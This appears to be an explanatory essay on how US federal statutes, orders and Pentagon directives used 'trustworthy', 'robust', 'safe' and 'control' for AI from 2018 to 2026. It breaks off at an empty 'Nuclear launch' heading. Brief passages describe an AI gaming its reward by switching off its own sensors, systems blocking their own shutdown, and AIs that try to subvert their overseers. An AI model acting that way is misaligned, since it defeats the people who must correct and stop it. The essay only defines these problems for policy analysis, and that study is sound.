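# How safety, control and trust words changed meaning in US federal AI law, 2018 to 2026

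## What the words mean in research and how federal texts give words force

Since 2018, drafters of US federal statutes, bills, presidential orders and agency documents on artificial intelligence (AI) have described their aims in a small set of words: trustworthy, robust, safe, secure and control. Engineers and computer scientists used these words first, often more narrowly and not always in one sense. Federal texts can give the words legal force, and how much depends on the kind of text and where the word appears in it. If "safe" appears in a sentence that tells an agency what it must test, it can affect how the agency uses its staff and money for years, but in the title of a bill that never passes, it changes no one's obligations.

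### Safety

In engineering, safety means keeping the risk of harm from a system below an accepted level. Engineers estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, compare the result with that level, and add safeguards until the system meets it. A bridge or aircraft can be safe in this sense even though none is free of risk. Someone has to choose the accepted level, and a rule can then cite it.

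These methods carry over to machine learning only in part. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that software safety engineering relies on an explicitly programmed control structure, whereas a machine-learning system acquires most of its behavior in training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave "safety" a meaning that fits such systems. It defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from poor design, and sorts them by where the design goes wrong.

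"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designer may give it the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). The designer may also know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. For example, the robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object (scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, a robot that learns poorly may try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration) or carry office habits onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

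None of the five problems had an accepted level of harm that a rule could cite. It is hard even to write a formula that keeps a robot from breaking a vase. A designer could subtract a penalty d(s_i, s_0) from the robot's reward, where d is the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. The robot would then leave the vase alone, but it would also resist changes that people make to the room.

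Researchers did not settle on this sense either. Amodei and colleagues kept to practical faults in existing techniques and warned that talk of superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative. Yet *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls their 2016 paper a landmark while describing AI safety as a field about the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability. A 2022 list by Hendrycks and colleagues, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* summarizes, widened the term to cover robustness, monitoring, alignment, and "systemic safety", which concerns the setting in which people use a system, including cyber threats that AI makes worse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tests three of the 2016 problems against real cases and concentrates on aspects that existing frameworks handle badly. *How Could AI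 Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still uses the 2016 categories to sort accidental harm.

Security is a separate topic in this literature. It concerns people who deliberately attack or misuse a system, while accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. Amodei and colleagues listed security with privacy and fairness as work they supported but were not discussing.

### Robustness, alignment and trustworthiness

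In its broad sense, robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when conditions change, as they can on a factory floor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical standards, later adopted this sense.

Many machine-learning papers use the word for something narrower, adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make the system fail. The condition is exact. Take a classifier f, an input x such as a photograph, and the correct label y. The classifier is robust at x if

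f(x + d) = y for every change d with ‖d‖ < e.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change, often the largest change to any single pixel value, and e is a bound that the researchers choose. For small color images a common choice is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of each color value, a change that a person hardly notices. The word "every" makes this a hard test because the condition must hold even for the worst change an attacker could find within the bound, while ordinary accuracy is measured on the photograph as it arrives. Researchers usually test the condition by searching for a d that produces a wrong label. Finding one refutes the claim of robustness at x, but a failed search is only weak evidence for the claim, since a better search may succeed. Mathematical proofs that no such d exists take a lot of computation for large models.

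A classifier can be robust in one sense but not the other. Fog can change pixel values by far more than e, so a classifier that meets the narrow condition may still fail on a foggy road. Tiny crafted changes may also defeat a classifier that copes with weather. Hendrycks and colleagues use the one word for both kinds of resilience. That suits a research agenda, but an official who had to certify a system as "robust" under a testing requirement would not know which test to run.

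Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes one part of the alignment problem using two sets of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Π contains every policy a system could follow, and Π_H contains only those that meet the stated human and safety criteria. Specification fails when optimizing the written objective can select a policy outside Π_H. On this account, safety requires only that the system's behavior meet the requirements of its deployment, not that every gain in the task score also serve every human value. Alignment and safety overlap but are not the same. A system that pursues the intended goal clumsily can cause an accident, and a system that faithfully serves a user with a harmful goal is aligned with that user but dangerous to others.

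Trustworthy AI is AI that has a listed set of good properties, such as being reliable, safe, secure, explainable and fair. No single measurement corresponds to trustworthiness, so the word's meaning depends on the list, and lists differ. Improving one property can also weaken another. For instance, training a classifier to resist altered images often lowers its accuracy on unaltered ones. Whoever calls a system trustworthy has to decide how much of one property to give up for another, and readers can't tell from the word alone what was decided.

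### Three uses of "control"

Human control is people's authority and practical ability to direct, limit or stop a system. An operator may have permission to shut a machine down but no way to do it in time. Amodei and colleagues pointed to early research on keeping a system from blocking its own shutdown, and noted that machines running industrial processes can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

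Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, limit or stop an AI system. A rule about human control gives someone authority, while a rule about loss of control describes an event that officials might have to prevent, detect or report.

Finally, "AI control" refers to a research program on getting useful work safely from AI systems that may be trying to subvert the people in charge of them.

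### Which federal texts bind, and whom

Federal texts differ greatly in force. The table ranks the five kinds that matter most for AI policy, strongest first.

| Text | Who issues it | Whom it can bind | What ends or changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, usually with the President's signature | Anyone it covers, including companies | Congress, a built-in expiry date, or a court that finds it unconstitutional |
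| Executive order | The President | Mainly federal agencies; others where the Constitution or a statute gives the President that power | A later order, or Congress where it had delegated the power |
| OMB memorandum | The White House Office of Management and Budget | Federal agencies | A later memorandum |
| NIST guidance | NIST | No one by itself | A revision by NIST |
| Bill | A member of Congress | No one until Congress enacts it | The end of the two-year Congress |

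Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that an executive order has the force of law only if the President draws on Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. Any later President can generally revoke it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, an order that contradicts a statute has no legal effect unless the President's own exclusive constitutional authority supports it. OMB circulates draft orders among agencies, and Richards cites research in which former officials described debates over precise wording that commonly ran to three drafts and three rounds of comments. Presidents have also issued important orders without this process.

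Voluntary guidance can gain force when a binding text incorporates it. NIST cannot make a company follow its definition of robustness, but Congress could write that definition into a statute, and OMB could tell agencies to buy only products that meet it.

### Five places for a word

A word can appear in a text's title, findings, definitions, duties or program names. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2022), a guide for members of Congress and their staff, explains how courts treat words in most of these places.

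Titles have little legal force. A bill's long title comes before the enacting clause and never becomes law. The short title does become law, but drafters often choose its words for effect or to spell an acronym, as in the PROTECT Act. Judges use titles and headings to resolve doubts about the operative text, but not to override its plain wording.

Findings, the passages in which Congress states why it is acting, create no rights or duties by themselves, but they can affect the outcome of a close case. In 2002 the Supreme Court read "disability" narrowly in the Americans with Disabilities Act, partly because the number of disabled Americans given in the findings seemed too small for a broad reading. Congress rejected that interpretation in 2008. A finding that AI should be safe would therefore not require anyone to make it safe, though it might affect how a judge interprets a requirement elsewhere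 in the act.

A legal definition replaces a word's ordinary meaning wherever the definition applies. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, defines a whistleblower as someone who reports a violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who had reported only to senior management claimed protection from retaliation, and an appeals court agreed with him. The Supreme Court reversed in 2018 because he had not reported to the Commission, as the definition required. Congress used "includes" in its 2018 definition of artificial intelligence, which normally leaves a definition open to things it doesn't list, whereas "means" normally limits it to what is stated.

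If Congress leaves a word undefined, courts give it the ordinary meaning it had when the law passed, and they often consult dictionaries to find it. Terms of art are an exception. In 2002 the Supreme Court treated "sampling" as a technical term from statistics because Congress had written of "the statistical method known as 'sampling'". An undefined "robust" would be harder to interpret. A dictionary would define it as something like "strong", an engineer would use the broad technical sense, and many machine-learning researchers would use the condition on f(x + d). The drafters could avoid the dispute by defining the word in one sentence.

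Words gain legal force through duties. "Shall" usually creates a requirement and "may" gives permission, although a phrase such as "shall have the authority to" only empowers an official. If a statute says that an agency shall test systems for safety, the agency has to decide what safety means. But Killion warns that a prohibition without an enforcement mechanism may not reduce the conduct it forbids.

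The name of a program or office does not determine what it must do, which depends on the provisions that set its functions. But names are reused in budget requests, job titles and calls for research proposals, and people outside government read them as statements of purpose. An agency that chose an office's name itself can also change it, while a name that Congress wrote into a statute stays there until Congress amends it.

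### From authorization to solicitation

Money reaches a researcher in stages, and the words that govern it can change at each one. An authorization is a statutory provision that gives an agency the power to act, for example by creating a research program. It often suggests a sum. An appropriation is the provision that lets the agency spend money from the Treasury. Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* that an authorization by itself provides no funds, and that Congress may later give a program less than the authorized sum or nothing, even if the authorization sets a minimum. An agency generally cannot run an unfunded program with money meant for other purposes. The President cannot fill the gap by order either, because an executive order without a statute behind it does not count as an authorization under House rules.

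The sequence comes from House and Senate rules, and Congress often departs from it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that $461 billion of the appropriations for 2022 was associated with 422 expired authorizations. A large authorization in an AI bill is therefore poor evidence that the money was spent, and its expiration is poor evidence that spending stopped.

When Congress appropriates money to carry out an authorization, the agency must spend it for the authorized purpose unless the appropriation act provides otherwise. The wording of that purpose therefore affects what the agency can fund, but it may leave the agency a lot of discretion. Appropriators have increasingly granted lump sums and relied on the authorizing statutes to guide agencies. For example, Congress might authorize $20 million a year for research on "trustworthy AI" at the National Science Foundation, a major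 federal funder of university research, and then appropriate one large sum for all the foundation's research. Foundation officials would decide how much of it to spend on trustworthy AI, then publish a solicitation, the call for proposals that states what the agency will fund.

Applicants tailor their proposals to the solicitation, so its vocabulary can matter more to a laboratory than anything in the statute. A new word in the solicitation may attract different projects, or the same projects under new descriptions. For example, a scientist who studies altered images can present the work as trustworthy, robust, safe or secure AI without changing an experiment.

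### Definitions after *Loper Bright*

Until 2024, agencies had considerable power to decide what a vague word in a statute meant. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, a court that found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept any permissible reading by the agency in charge, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to use their own judgment on questions of law, and that ambiguity alone does not give an agency the power to decide what a statute means.

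The change makes it riskier to leave a word undefined. If a statute required developers to show that their models are "safe" without defining the word, a court before the decision would probably have accepted either the engineering sense or the accident sense, whichever the agency in charge chose. Now a judge would look for the single best reading. The agency's view can still persuade the judge, especially if the agency formed it when the law was new and has held to it since. An agency that replaces its vocabulary with each administration would be less persuasive.

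The Court said that Congress may expressly let an agency define a term, and it cited a labor law with exemptions "defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". Congress may also use flexible words such as "reasonable" that leave an agency room, with courts policing the limits. But it can no longer stay silent and count on judges to defer. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, therefore goes too far when it concludes that lawmakers "can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies". The handbook is more convincing when it warns that drafters often copy whole definitions from earlier laws with quite different goals, so a careless definition can spread from law to law.

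*Loper Bright* matters only when a dispute over a statute reaches a court. Most federal writing about AI is voluntary guidance or instructions to agencies, and courts will never review much of it. So the questions for any federal text that calls for trustworthy, robust, safe or controllable AI are where the word appears and what duty, power or money depends on it.

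## How "trustworthy" became the federal word, 2018 to 2020

Before 2018, "trustworthy" appeared in federal AI documents only as one adjective among several. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the program that coordinates federal research on computing and networks. The plan called for systems that are "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy" under the fourth of its seven strategies, which was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, but it did not define any of the three words.

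### Long-term safety in the 2016 and 2019 research plans

The 2016 safety chapter did cover long-term safety and value alignment. Its last heading is "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", and the paragraph below it concerns systems that might one day rewrite their own software. Officials wanted four kinds of research on such systems:

- architectures that check a system's behavior against its designers' original goals
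- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods by which a system could infer its users' values and intentions
- value frameworks that provably resist self-modification

Earlier in the chapter, the plan lists "goal misspecification" among the main difficulties, meaning that the program's goals may not match those the programmer intended. It cites a paper by Amodei and colleagues that had described the same fault a few months before.

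However, long-term safety got one paragraph, in a chapter mostly about nearer problems such as explaining a system's decisions, testing it and defending it from attack. A companion White House report made the priority explicit, in a passage quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from very capable AI. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across agencies, concluded that long-term concerns about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The committee reasoned that near- and medium-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, because working on present security, privacy and safety risks was the best preparation for later ones. That argument depends on present methods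 carrying over to much more capable systems.

The Trump administration's 2019 edition kept the old chapter almost word for word, including the paragraph on self-modifying systems, and added a new opening titled "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems". The new text is mostly about attackers, who can fool a system with altered inputs, corrupt its training data or extract private information from it. Officials listed three new research programs under this strategy, two from the intelligence agencies' research arm and one from the Pentagon's. All three dealt with attacks on AI, not with systems that modify themselves, although the new text did call for methods of "containment" that keep up with AI's growing capability.

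The two editions also used "robust" differently. In 2016 officials used it in the broad sense, writing that critical systems must be robust to handle accidents and should also be secure against deliberate attack. In the 2019 additions they used it to mean adversarial robustness, asking for provable guarantees of robustness against classes of adversaries. Because the new edition reprinted the old text, both senses appear in one chapter, and neither is defined.

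### Section 238 and the first definition of AI

The Congressional Research Service (2018) reported that the government had no official definition of AI, although two companion bills from December 2017 proposed one. Congress reused much of their wording in the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), which became law on August 13, 2018. Section 238 of the act, which concerns AI at the Defense Department, required a strategic plan. It also gave the Secretary of Defense a year to name a senior official to coordinate the department's AI work, according to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018).

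The official needed to know which projects fell under the new job, so section 238(g) lists five things that count as AI:

1. systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learn from data
2. systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or similar abilities
3. systems designed to think or act like a human
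4. techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
5. systems designed to act rationally, such as a robot that plans its way to a goal

Nothing in the list requires AI to be good in any respect. Human control comes up only in the first item, where a lack of oversight helps identify a system as AI.

In *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in the 2026 handbook on AI definitions, Dalton argues that the definition's breadth served the department's purposes. It gave the senior official authority over very different projects and let the department count its AI spending. But the fourth item could cover basic statistical models or programs that follow hand-written rules, which encourages managers to label ordinary software as AI to win funding. Dalton also wrongly credits the definition with the creation of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial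 Intelligence Center, which the department set up in June 2018, before the act became law. His broader point about influence is sounder, since Adams and colleagues count the section 238 definition among the four families to which almost every legal definition of AI belongs.

### "Reliable, robust, and trustworthy"

President Trump signed *Executive Order 13859*, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on February 11, 2019. Section 6(d) gave NIST 180 days to write a plan for federal work on technical standards "in support of reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems that use AI technologies". The order defines none of these adjectives, though it does define artificial intelligence, as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI".

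Only the standards plan depended on the word "trustworthy". Section 4 of the order, on funding, told research agencies to treat AI as a priority and budget accordingly, but did not require the AI to be trustworthy, safe or robust. An agency could therefore comply by funding faster image recognition. The order was also subject to the availability of appropriations, so it added no money.

In the order, trust also meant something the public should feel. One of its five guiding principles calls for "public trust and confidence in AI technologies", along with safeguards for privacy and civil liberties, so that Americans get the full benefit of the technology. On this view, people who distrust AI will not use it, and the economic gains will not happen.

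NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), submitted on time on August 9, was the first of these texts to give "trustworthy" some specific meaning, though not quite consistently. The summary lists seven subjects for trustworthiness standards: accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security. A box a few pages later adds accountability. Neither list mentions fairness or privacy. Both include safety as a characteristic of trustworthiness, yet the plan also treats safety and trustworthiness as separate areas among the nine that need standards.

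NIST wrote that the ability to analyze AI decisions and measure their trustworthiness "is limited", and that standards bodies were only beginning to consider the subject. It also warned that standards written too early can lock in the wrong technical solution and slow innovation. Its second recommendation was therefore for research on how to build aspects of trustworthiness into standards, including metrics and data sets for reliability and robustness. The other three concerned coordination among agencies, partnerships with companies, and international work.

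The plan put no obligation on any company. More than 40 organizations had commented on the draft, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Releases Its Plan to Develop AI Standards* (2019). A congressional committee later asked the Commerce Department to report within 180 days on carrying out the plan's recommendations, according to a NIST report to Congress. The first practical results of "trustworthy" were therefore a research agenda for standards writers and this reporting duty for the department.

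### Two instructions to agencies at the end of 2020

Executive Order 13859 also told OMB to instruct agencies on regulating AI, with the same 180-day deadline. OMB published a draft in January 2020 and the final memorandum, M-21-06, on November 17, 2020, about fifteen months late. It covers AI that companies and other private users develop and deploy. The first of its ten principles for regulators is public trust in AI, under which OMB repeated the order's phrase, telling agencies to promote "reliable, robust, and trustworthy AI applications". The other principles include fairness and non-discrimination, and safety and security. The memorandum applies only to "narrow" AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, and not to general AI.

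The memorandum directed regulators to send OMB their plans for following it, to weigh the costs of any rule, and to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard. An official could therefore cite trust to support a rule that reassured the public, or cite the same memorandum to oppose a rule that might slow adoption.

On December 3, 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government". This order dealt with the government's own AI. National security systems and the Defense Department, which had adopted ethical principles of its own that February, stayed outside it. Under its nine principles, an agency's use of AI must be:

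- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful and performance-driven
- accurate, reliable and effective
- safe, secure and resilient
- understandable
- responsible and traceable
- regularly monitored
- transparent
- accountable

Charlotte Stix, a policy researcher who has traced the history of the term, objects that the order puts "trustworthy AI" in its title without defining it. She is right that it contains no explicit definition, though its nine principles largely serve as one. A larger problem is that most of the principles describe how officials should behave. An agency that buys a translation program can be lawful and accountable if someone checks the program's output and answers for mistakes, but the program cannot be either by itself.

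The word "trustworthy" mattered more in this order than in the earlier one because agencies had to list their uses of AI each year, compare them with the principles, and either bring them into line or retire them. The order used section 238(g) as a "reference point" for its definition of AI, so a list written to organize Pentagon projects now helped determine which civilian software needed review.

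### The National AI Initiative Act

The word "trustworthy" entered statute on January 1, 2021, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress attached to that year's defense authorization act. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) chapter lists four purposes for the initiative. The first is to continue American leadership in AI research, and the second is to "lead the world in the development and use of trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The chapter's definitions section includes "community college" but not "trustworthy".

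Congress left the definitions to NIST. A separate section of the U.S. Code gave the agency two years to work on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, and requires the framework to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness. FindLaw's copy of the section lists these as explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability.

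These twelve terms describe different kinds of things. Safety and robustness are properties a system can have, while bias is usually a fault. Validation and verification are activities. In the terms of the 2016 research plan, testers verify that a system meets its specification and validate that it meets the user's needs. A system can pass both tests and still treat people unfairly if neither the specification nor the user required fairness. Congress included fairness, bias, ethics and privacy, which were not in NIST's 2019 lists, and left out accuracy, reliability and objectivity, which were. Only safety, security and explainability appear in both the 2019 lists and the act's list.

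Congress used "shall" for the framework, but in Justia's copy of the same section, NIST "may" support research and voluntary standards on the "safety and robustness" of AI systems. This permission extends to control and to both senses of robustness, withstanding unexpected inputs and withstanding adversarial attacks. NIST could do as much or as little of this work as its budget and priorities allowed. The act separately authorized money for AI research.

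Long-term safety nearly disappeared. The law requires a new strategic plan within two years and updates at least every three years, and the plan must support research on "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues". The list includes safety but not value alignment or systems that modify themselves. The closest the law comes to the 2016 paragraph is requiring a new advisory committee to report on the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence".

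### Two statutory definitions of AI

The 2020 act also added a second definition of AI, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. It describes such a system as using machine and human inputs to perceive its environment, turning what it perceives into a model by automated analysis, and using the model to work out options for information or action.

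| | Section 238(g), 2018 | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), 2020 act |
|---|---|---|
| Opening verb | "includes" | "means" |
| What counts | Any of five kinds of system or technique | One kind of system, with its steps described |
| Comparison with people | Central to several items | None |
| Role of people | Weak oversight is one mark of AI | People define the objectives |
| Nearest source | The 2017 bills | The OECD's 2019 definition |

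The 2020 definition is narrower than the 2018 one in some ways. A tax program that follows hand-written rules could fall under the 2018 list as a system that solves tasks requiring human-like cognition. It fits the 2020 definition less easily because it does not build a model from what it perceives. The 2020 definition also covers only systems, while the 2018 list includes techniques.

Two phrases in the definition look dated. "Predictions, recommendations or decisions" does not obviously include the content produced by systems that write text or draw pictures. "Human-defined objectives" assumes that people know and choose what a system is pursuing, which alignment researchers question. A lawyer could argue that a system pursuing a goal nobody gave it falls outside the definition, though a judge would probably answer that its developers had still set an objective in training. The OECD, an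 organization of mostly wealthy countries that develops shared policy, dropped "human-defined" from its own definition in 2023 and added "content". Congress has made neither change. Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a recent copy of the section, still has the 2020 wording and shows that Trump adopted this definition in a January 2025 order on AI.

### How far the word came from Europe

*Artificial intelligence by any other name* (Stix, 2022) traces "trustworthy AI" to a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission. The group published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018 and a final version in April 2019, which calls an AI system trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical, and technically and socially robust. The ethical part has seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination. The OECD's AI principles followed in May 2019. The United States was among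 the countries that endorsed them, and G20 ministers drew on them in June. Stix argues that the term lost content at each step. The OECD kept many of the European requirements but not all, and the G20 text used the term without defining it.

Stix's account of how the US borrowed the term from Europe is weaker. She compared US policy documents from before and after the European draft and found no variation of "trustworthy AI" in the earlier ones. But one of those earlier documents, the 2016 research plan, contains the phrase "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy". Executive Order 13859 appeared two months after the European draft, but its three adjectives look more like a revision of that American phrase than a translation of "lawful, ethical and robust". American computer security researchers also knew the word well, since the National Science Foundation had long run a program called Secure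 and Trustworthy Cyberspace. Stix acknowledges that it is hard to be certain whether US officials took the term from Europe or chose it independently.

There is better evidence of foreign influence after February 2019. The 2019 research plan mentions "a growing realization" that AI systems must be trustworthy, and the same passage cites the OECD and a meeting of G7 ministers as encouraging research to increase trust. The strongest evidence is the definition of AI in the 2020 act, which follows the OECD's 2019 definition almost word for word. Congress clearly borrowed that definition, but the use of "trustworthy" probably began in the US and was reinforced by European and OECD usage. Federal texts mostly left out the word's European meaning, and none in this period required an AI system to be lawful, ethical and robust to count as trustworthy.

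### Why both parties could use it

The initiative act began as H.R. 6216, a bipartisan bill that Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democratic chair of the House science committee, and Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, introduced in March 2020. One of the bill's findings was that the government "lacks clear understanding of the capabilities of artificial intelligence", including the ethical concerns it raises. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), has no such findings and goes straight from definitions to the initiative. Trump vetoed the defense act that contained the initiative act because of unrelated disputes about internet companies' legal immunity and the names of military bases, and both chambers overrode him by wide margins. Those votes are weak evidence of agreement about AI, since members were voting on the whole defense program.

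The wording explains more, because people with different aims could support it. A Republican who wanted faster adoption could support trustworthy AI because, as NIST put it, trust is "a key element in accelerating" the use of AI for economic growth. A Democrat worried about discrimination could point to fairness, bias and ethics in the act's list. Members of both parties who feared China could treat the word as a selling point for American products, and the OECD principles also describe trustworthiness as something countries can compete on. Nobody had to rank these aims, and because the standards were voluntary, companies had no reason to fight the word as a regulation. "Safe" would have been a harder choice because it raises the question of how much harm is acceptable.

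The same looseness leads to the main objection, that "trustworthy" describes a public feeling more than a property of a system. People trust things that don't deserve it, and an agency could raise trust with a friendlier interface or a publicity campaign without changing the system's error rate. Stix makes a related argument that passengers do not usually call an airplane trustworthy. They rely on it because it has passed the necessary tests, and if they trust anyone, it is the people and institutions behind the tests. She adds that the word suggests a machine has intentions of its own, and that companies can put it on products at will because no law governs the label.

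Trust is an attitude, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that attitude, whether or not anyone holds it. A dependable medical scanner, for example, is trustworthy even if patients fear it. Stix also draws this distinction, and she credits the European group with turning "trustworthy" into requirements that people can check.

The reply is correct about the word, but federal drafters often blurred the trustworthiness of systems with the public's trust in them. Executive Order 13859 calls for trustworthy systems in one section and public confidence in another, and M-21-06 lists public trust first among its principles. Before the word could describe a system, someone had to define each item on the list and say how to test for it. In 2019 NIST wrote that it could do this only to a limited extent, but Congress still gave it until January 2023 to write the definitions.

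## Human control of weapons and nuclear decisions, 2012 to 2026

By the time civilian agencies began using the word "trustworthy", the Defense Department already had its own vocabulary, dating from 2012, for the decisions a person must make before a machine uses force.

The founding text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy any country announced on fully autonomous weapons. A directive binds the department's own staff and forces, much as an OMB memorandum binds agencies, and the department can rewrite it. Its main rule requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023),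 which replaced the first version, kept those words.

### What the directive requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. If an officer fires a missile at a particular formation of tanks and the missile steers itself there, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the officer sends out a drone to strike any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, because under the 2023 glossary, a general class of targets does not count as the operator's selection. These classifications would be the same even if the missile's software were more sophisticated than the drone's.

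The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

Before the military fields a weapon, the officials must verify that the weapon's interface, the military's doctrine and the crew's training together allow people to exercise judgment. A very accurate drone should fail if its crew cannot tell what it will attack, and the same drone could pass after better training, with no change to its software. Because the requirement concerns a person's part in a decision, testing the AI model alone cannot show whether a weapon meets it.

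The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither version explains which levels of judgment are "appropriate". The US delegation defended the word in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, saying it was deliberately flexible because the right level differs between weapons and settings. This flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers both missile defenses and attack drones, but it also means the officials who approve a weapon decide what the standard requires of it.

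### "Governable" and the 2020 principles

On February 21, 2020, the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for the department's AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to all of its AI, from logistics software to weapons. Under "responsible", personnel must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which repeats the directive's idea. Under "governable", engineers must build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and there must be a way to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

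The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, had drafted the principles in 2019. Its draft called for "human or automated" disengagement. The adopted text omits those words, so it leaves open whether a person or another program disengages the system.

Of the Pentagon's control terms, "governable" comes closest to describing a property of a machine, because engineers can test whether an off switch works. But a working switch gives people little control if they have no time to use it. Human Rights Watch made this point to diplomats in May 2025, according to a disarmament group's account of the Geneva talks (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

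### What changed in 2023

A defense official called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to a Department of Defense news story. *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the new text by Scharre (2023), describes it as the first major policy update since 2012. Scharre had led the group that drafted the original. The main rule stayed the same, but officials reworded several passages about control.

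| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of targets for semi-autonomous weapons | "human control is retained" | "operator control is retained" |
| Hostile takeover | "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | May not select people as targets | May select only materiel |
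| Waiver in urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

In 2012, "loss of control" mainly meant an enemy seizing or hijacking a weapon. Civilian AI bills later used the phrase to mean people losing the ability to stop an AI system. Another paragraph of the 2023 directive still requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so the last row matters less than it seems to.

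The revision also brought in other words from civilian AI policy. Military services must use "robust AI" in both senses of the term, meaning AI that holds up in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks. A new glossary passage defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. This is the engineering sense of safety, and the department decides what level is acceptable. The directive now also requires weapons to comply with the 2020 principles, which made "governable" part of the weapons approval process.

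### Why the department kept "judgment"

"Meaningful human control" was not yet in wide use when officials wrote the 2012 directive. Article 36, a British group, popularized the phrase in 2013, and campaigners and many governments adopted it. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that wants a treaty, says there can be no real responsibility for an attack without meaningful human control, and that users' understanding of how their weapon works is a key part of it. By 2023 the Pentagon had known the phrase for a decade and chose not to adopt it.

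American delegates have given three main reasons. In the 2018 paper they argued that a person can control a weapon while exercising little judgment, for example by reflexively pressing a button to approve every strike. In May 2025, Varella reports, they said that international humanitarian law, the law governing how wars are fought, does not require human control. They also said that governments interpret the term differently, and that the talks should spell out existing rules and specific measures instead.

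The first argument is good, but it shows only that control is not enough, and campaigners could answer that a person needs both control and judgment. Britain and Australia agreed with the second argument, that the law contains no separate requirement of control, but Britain added that forces cannot comply with the law without control. The complaint about vagueness applies equally to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

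The United States has evidence that governments interpret "human control" differently. Russia opposed the Geneva wording, yet it says human control is important and wants each state to choose the forms it takes. A government can therefore endorse "human control" without accepting any particular limit. In a statement to the talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) partly conceded the point by treating the description of the prohibited weapons as more important than the exact term. The United States also has a less principled reason for its position. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the leading developers of these weapons want more freedom to act, which a looser standard would give them.

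### Nuclear launch

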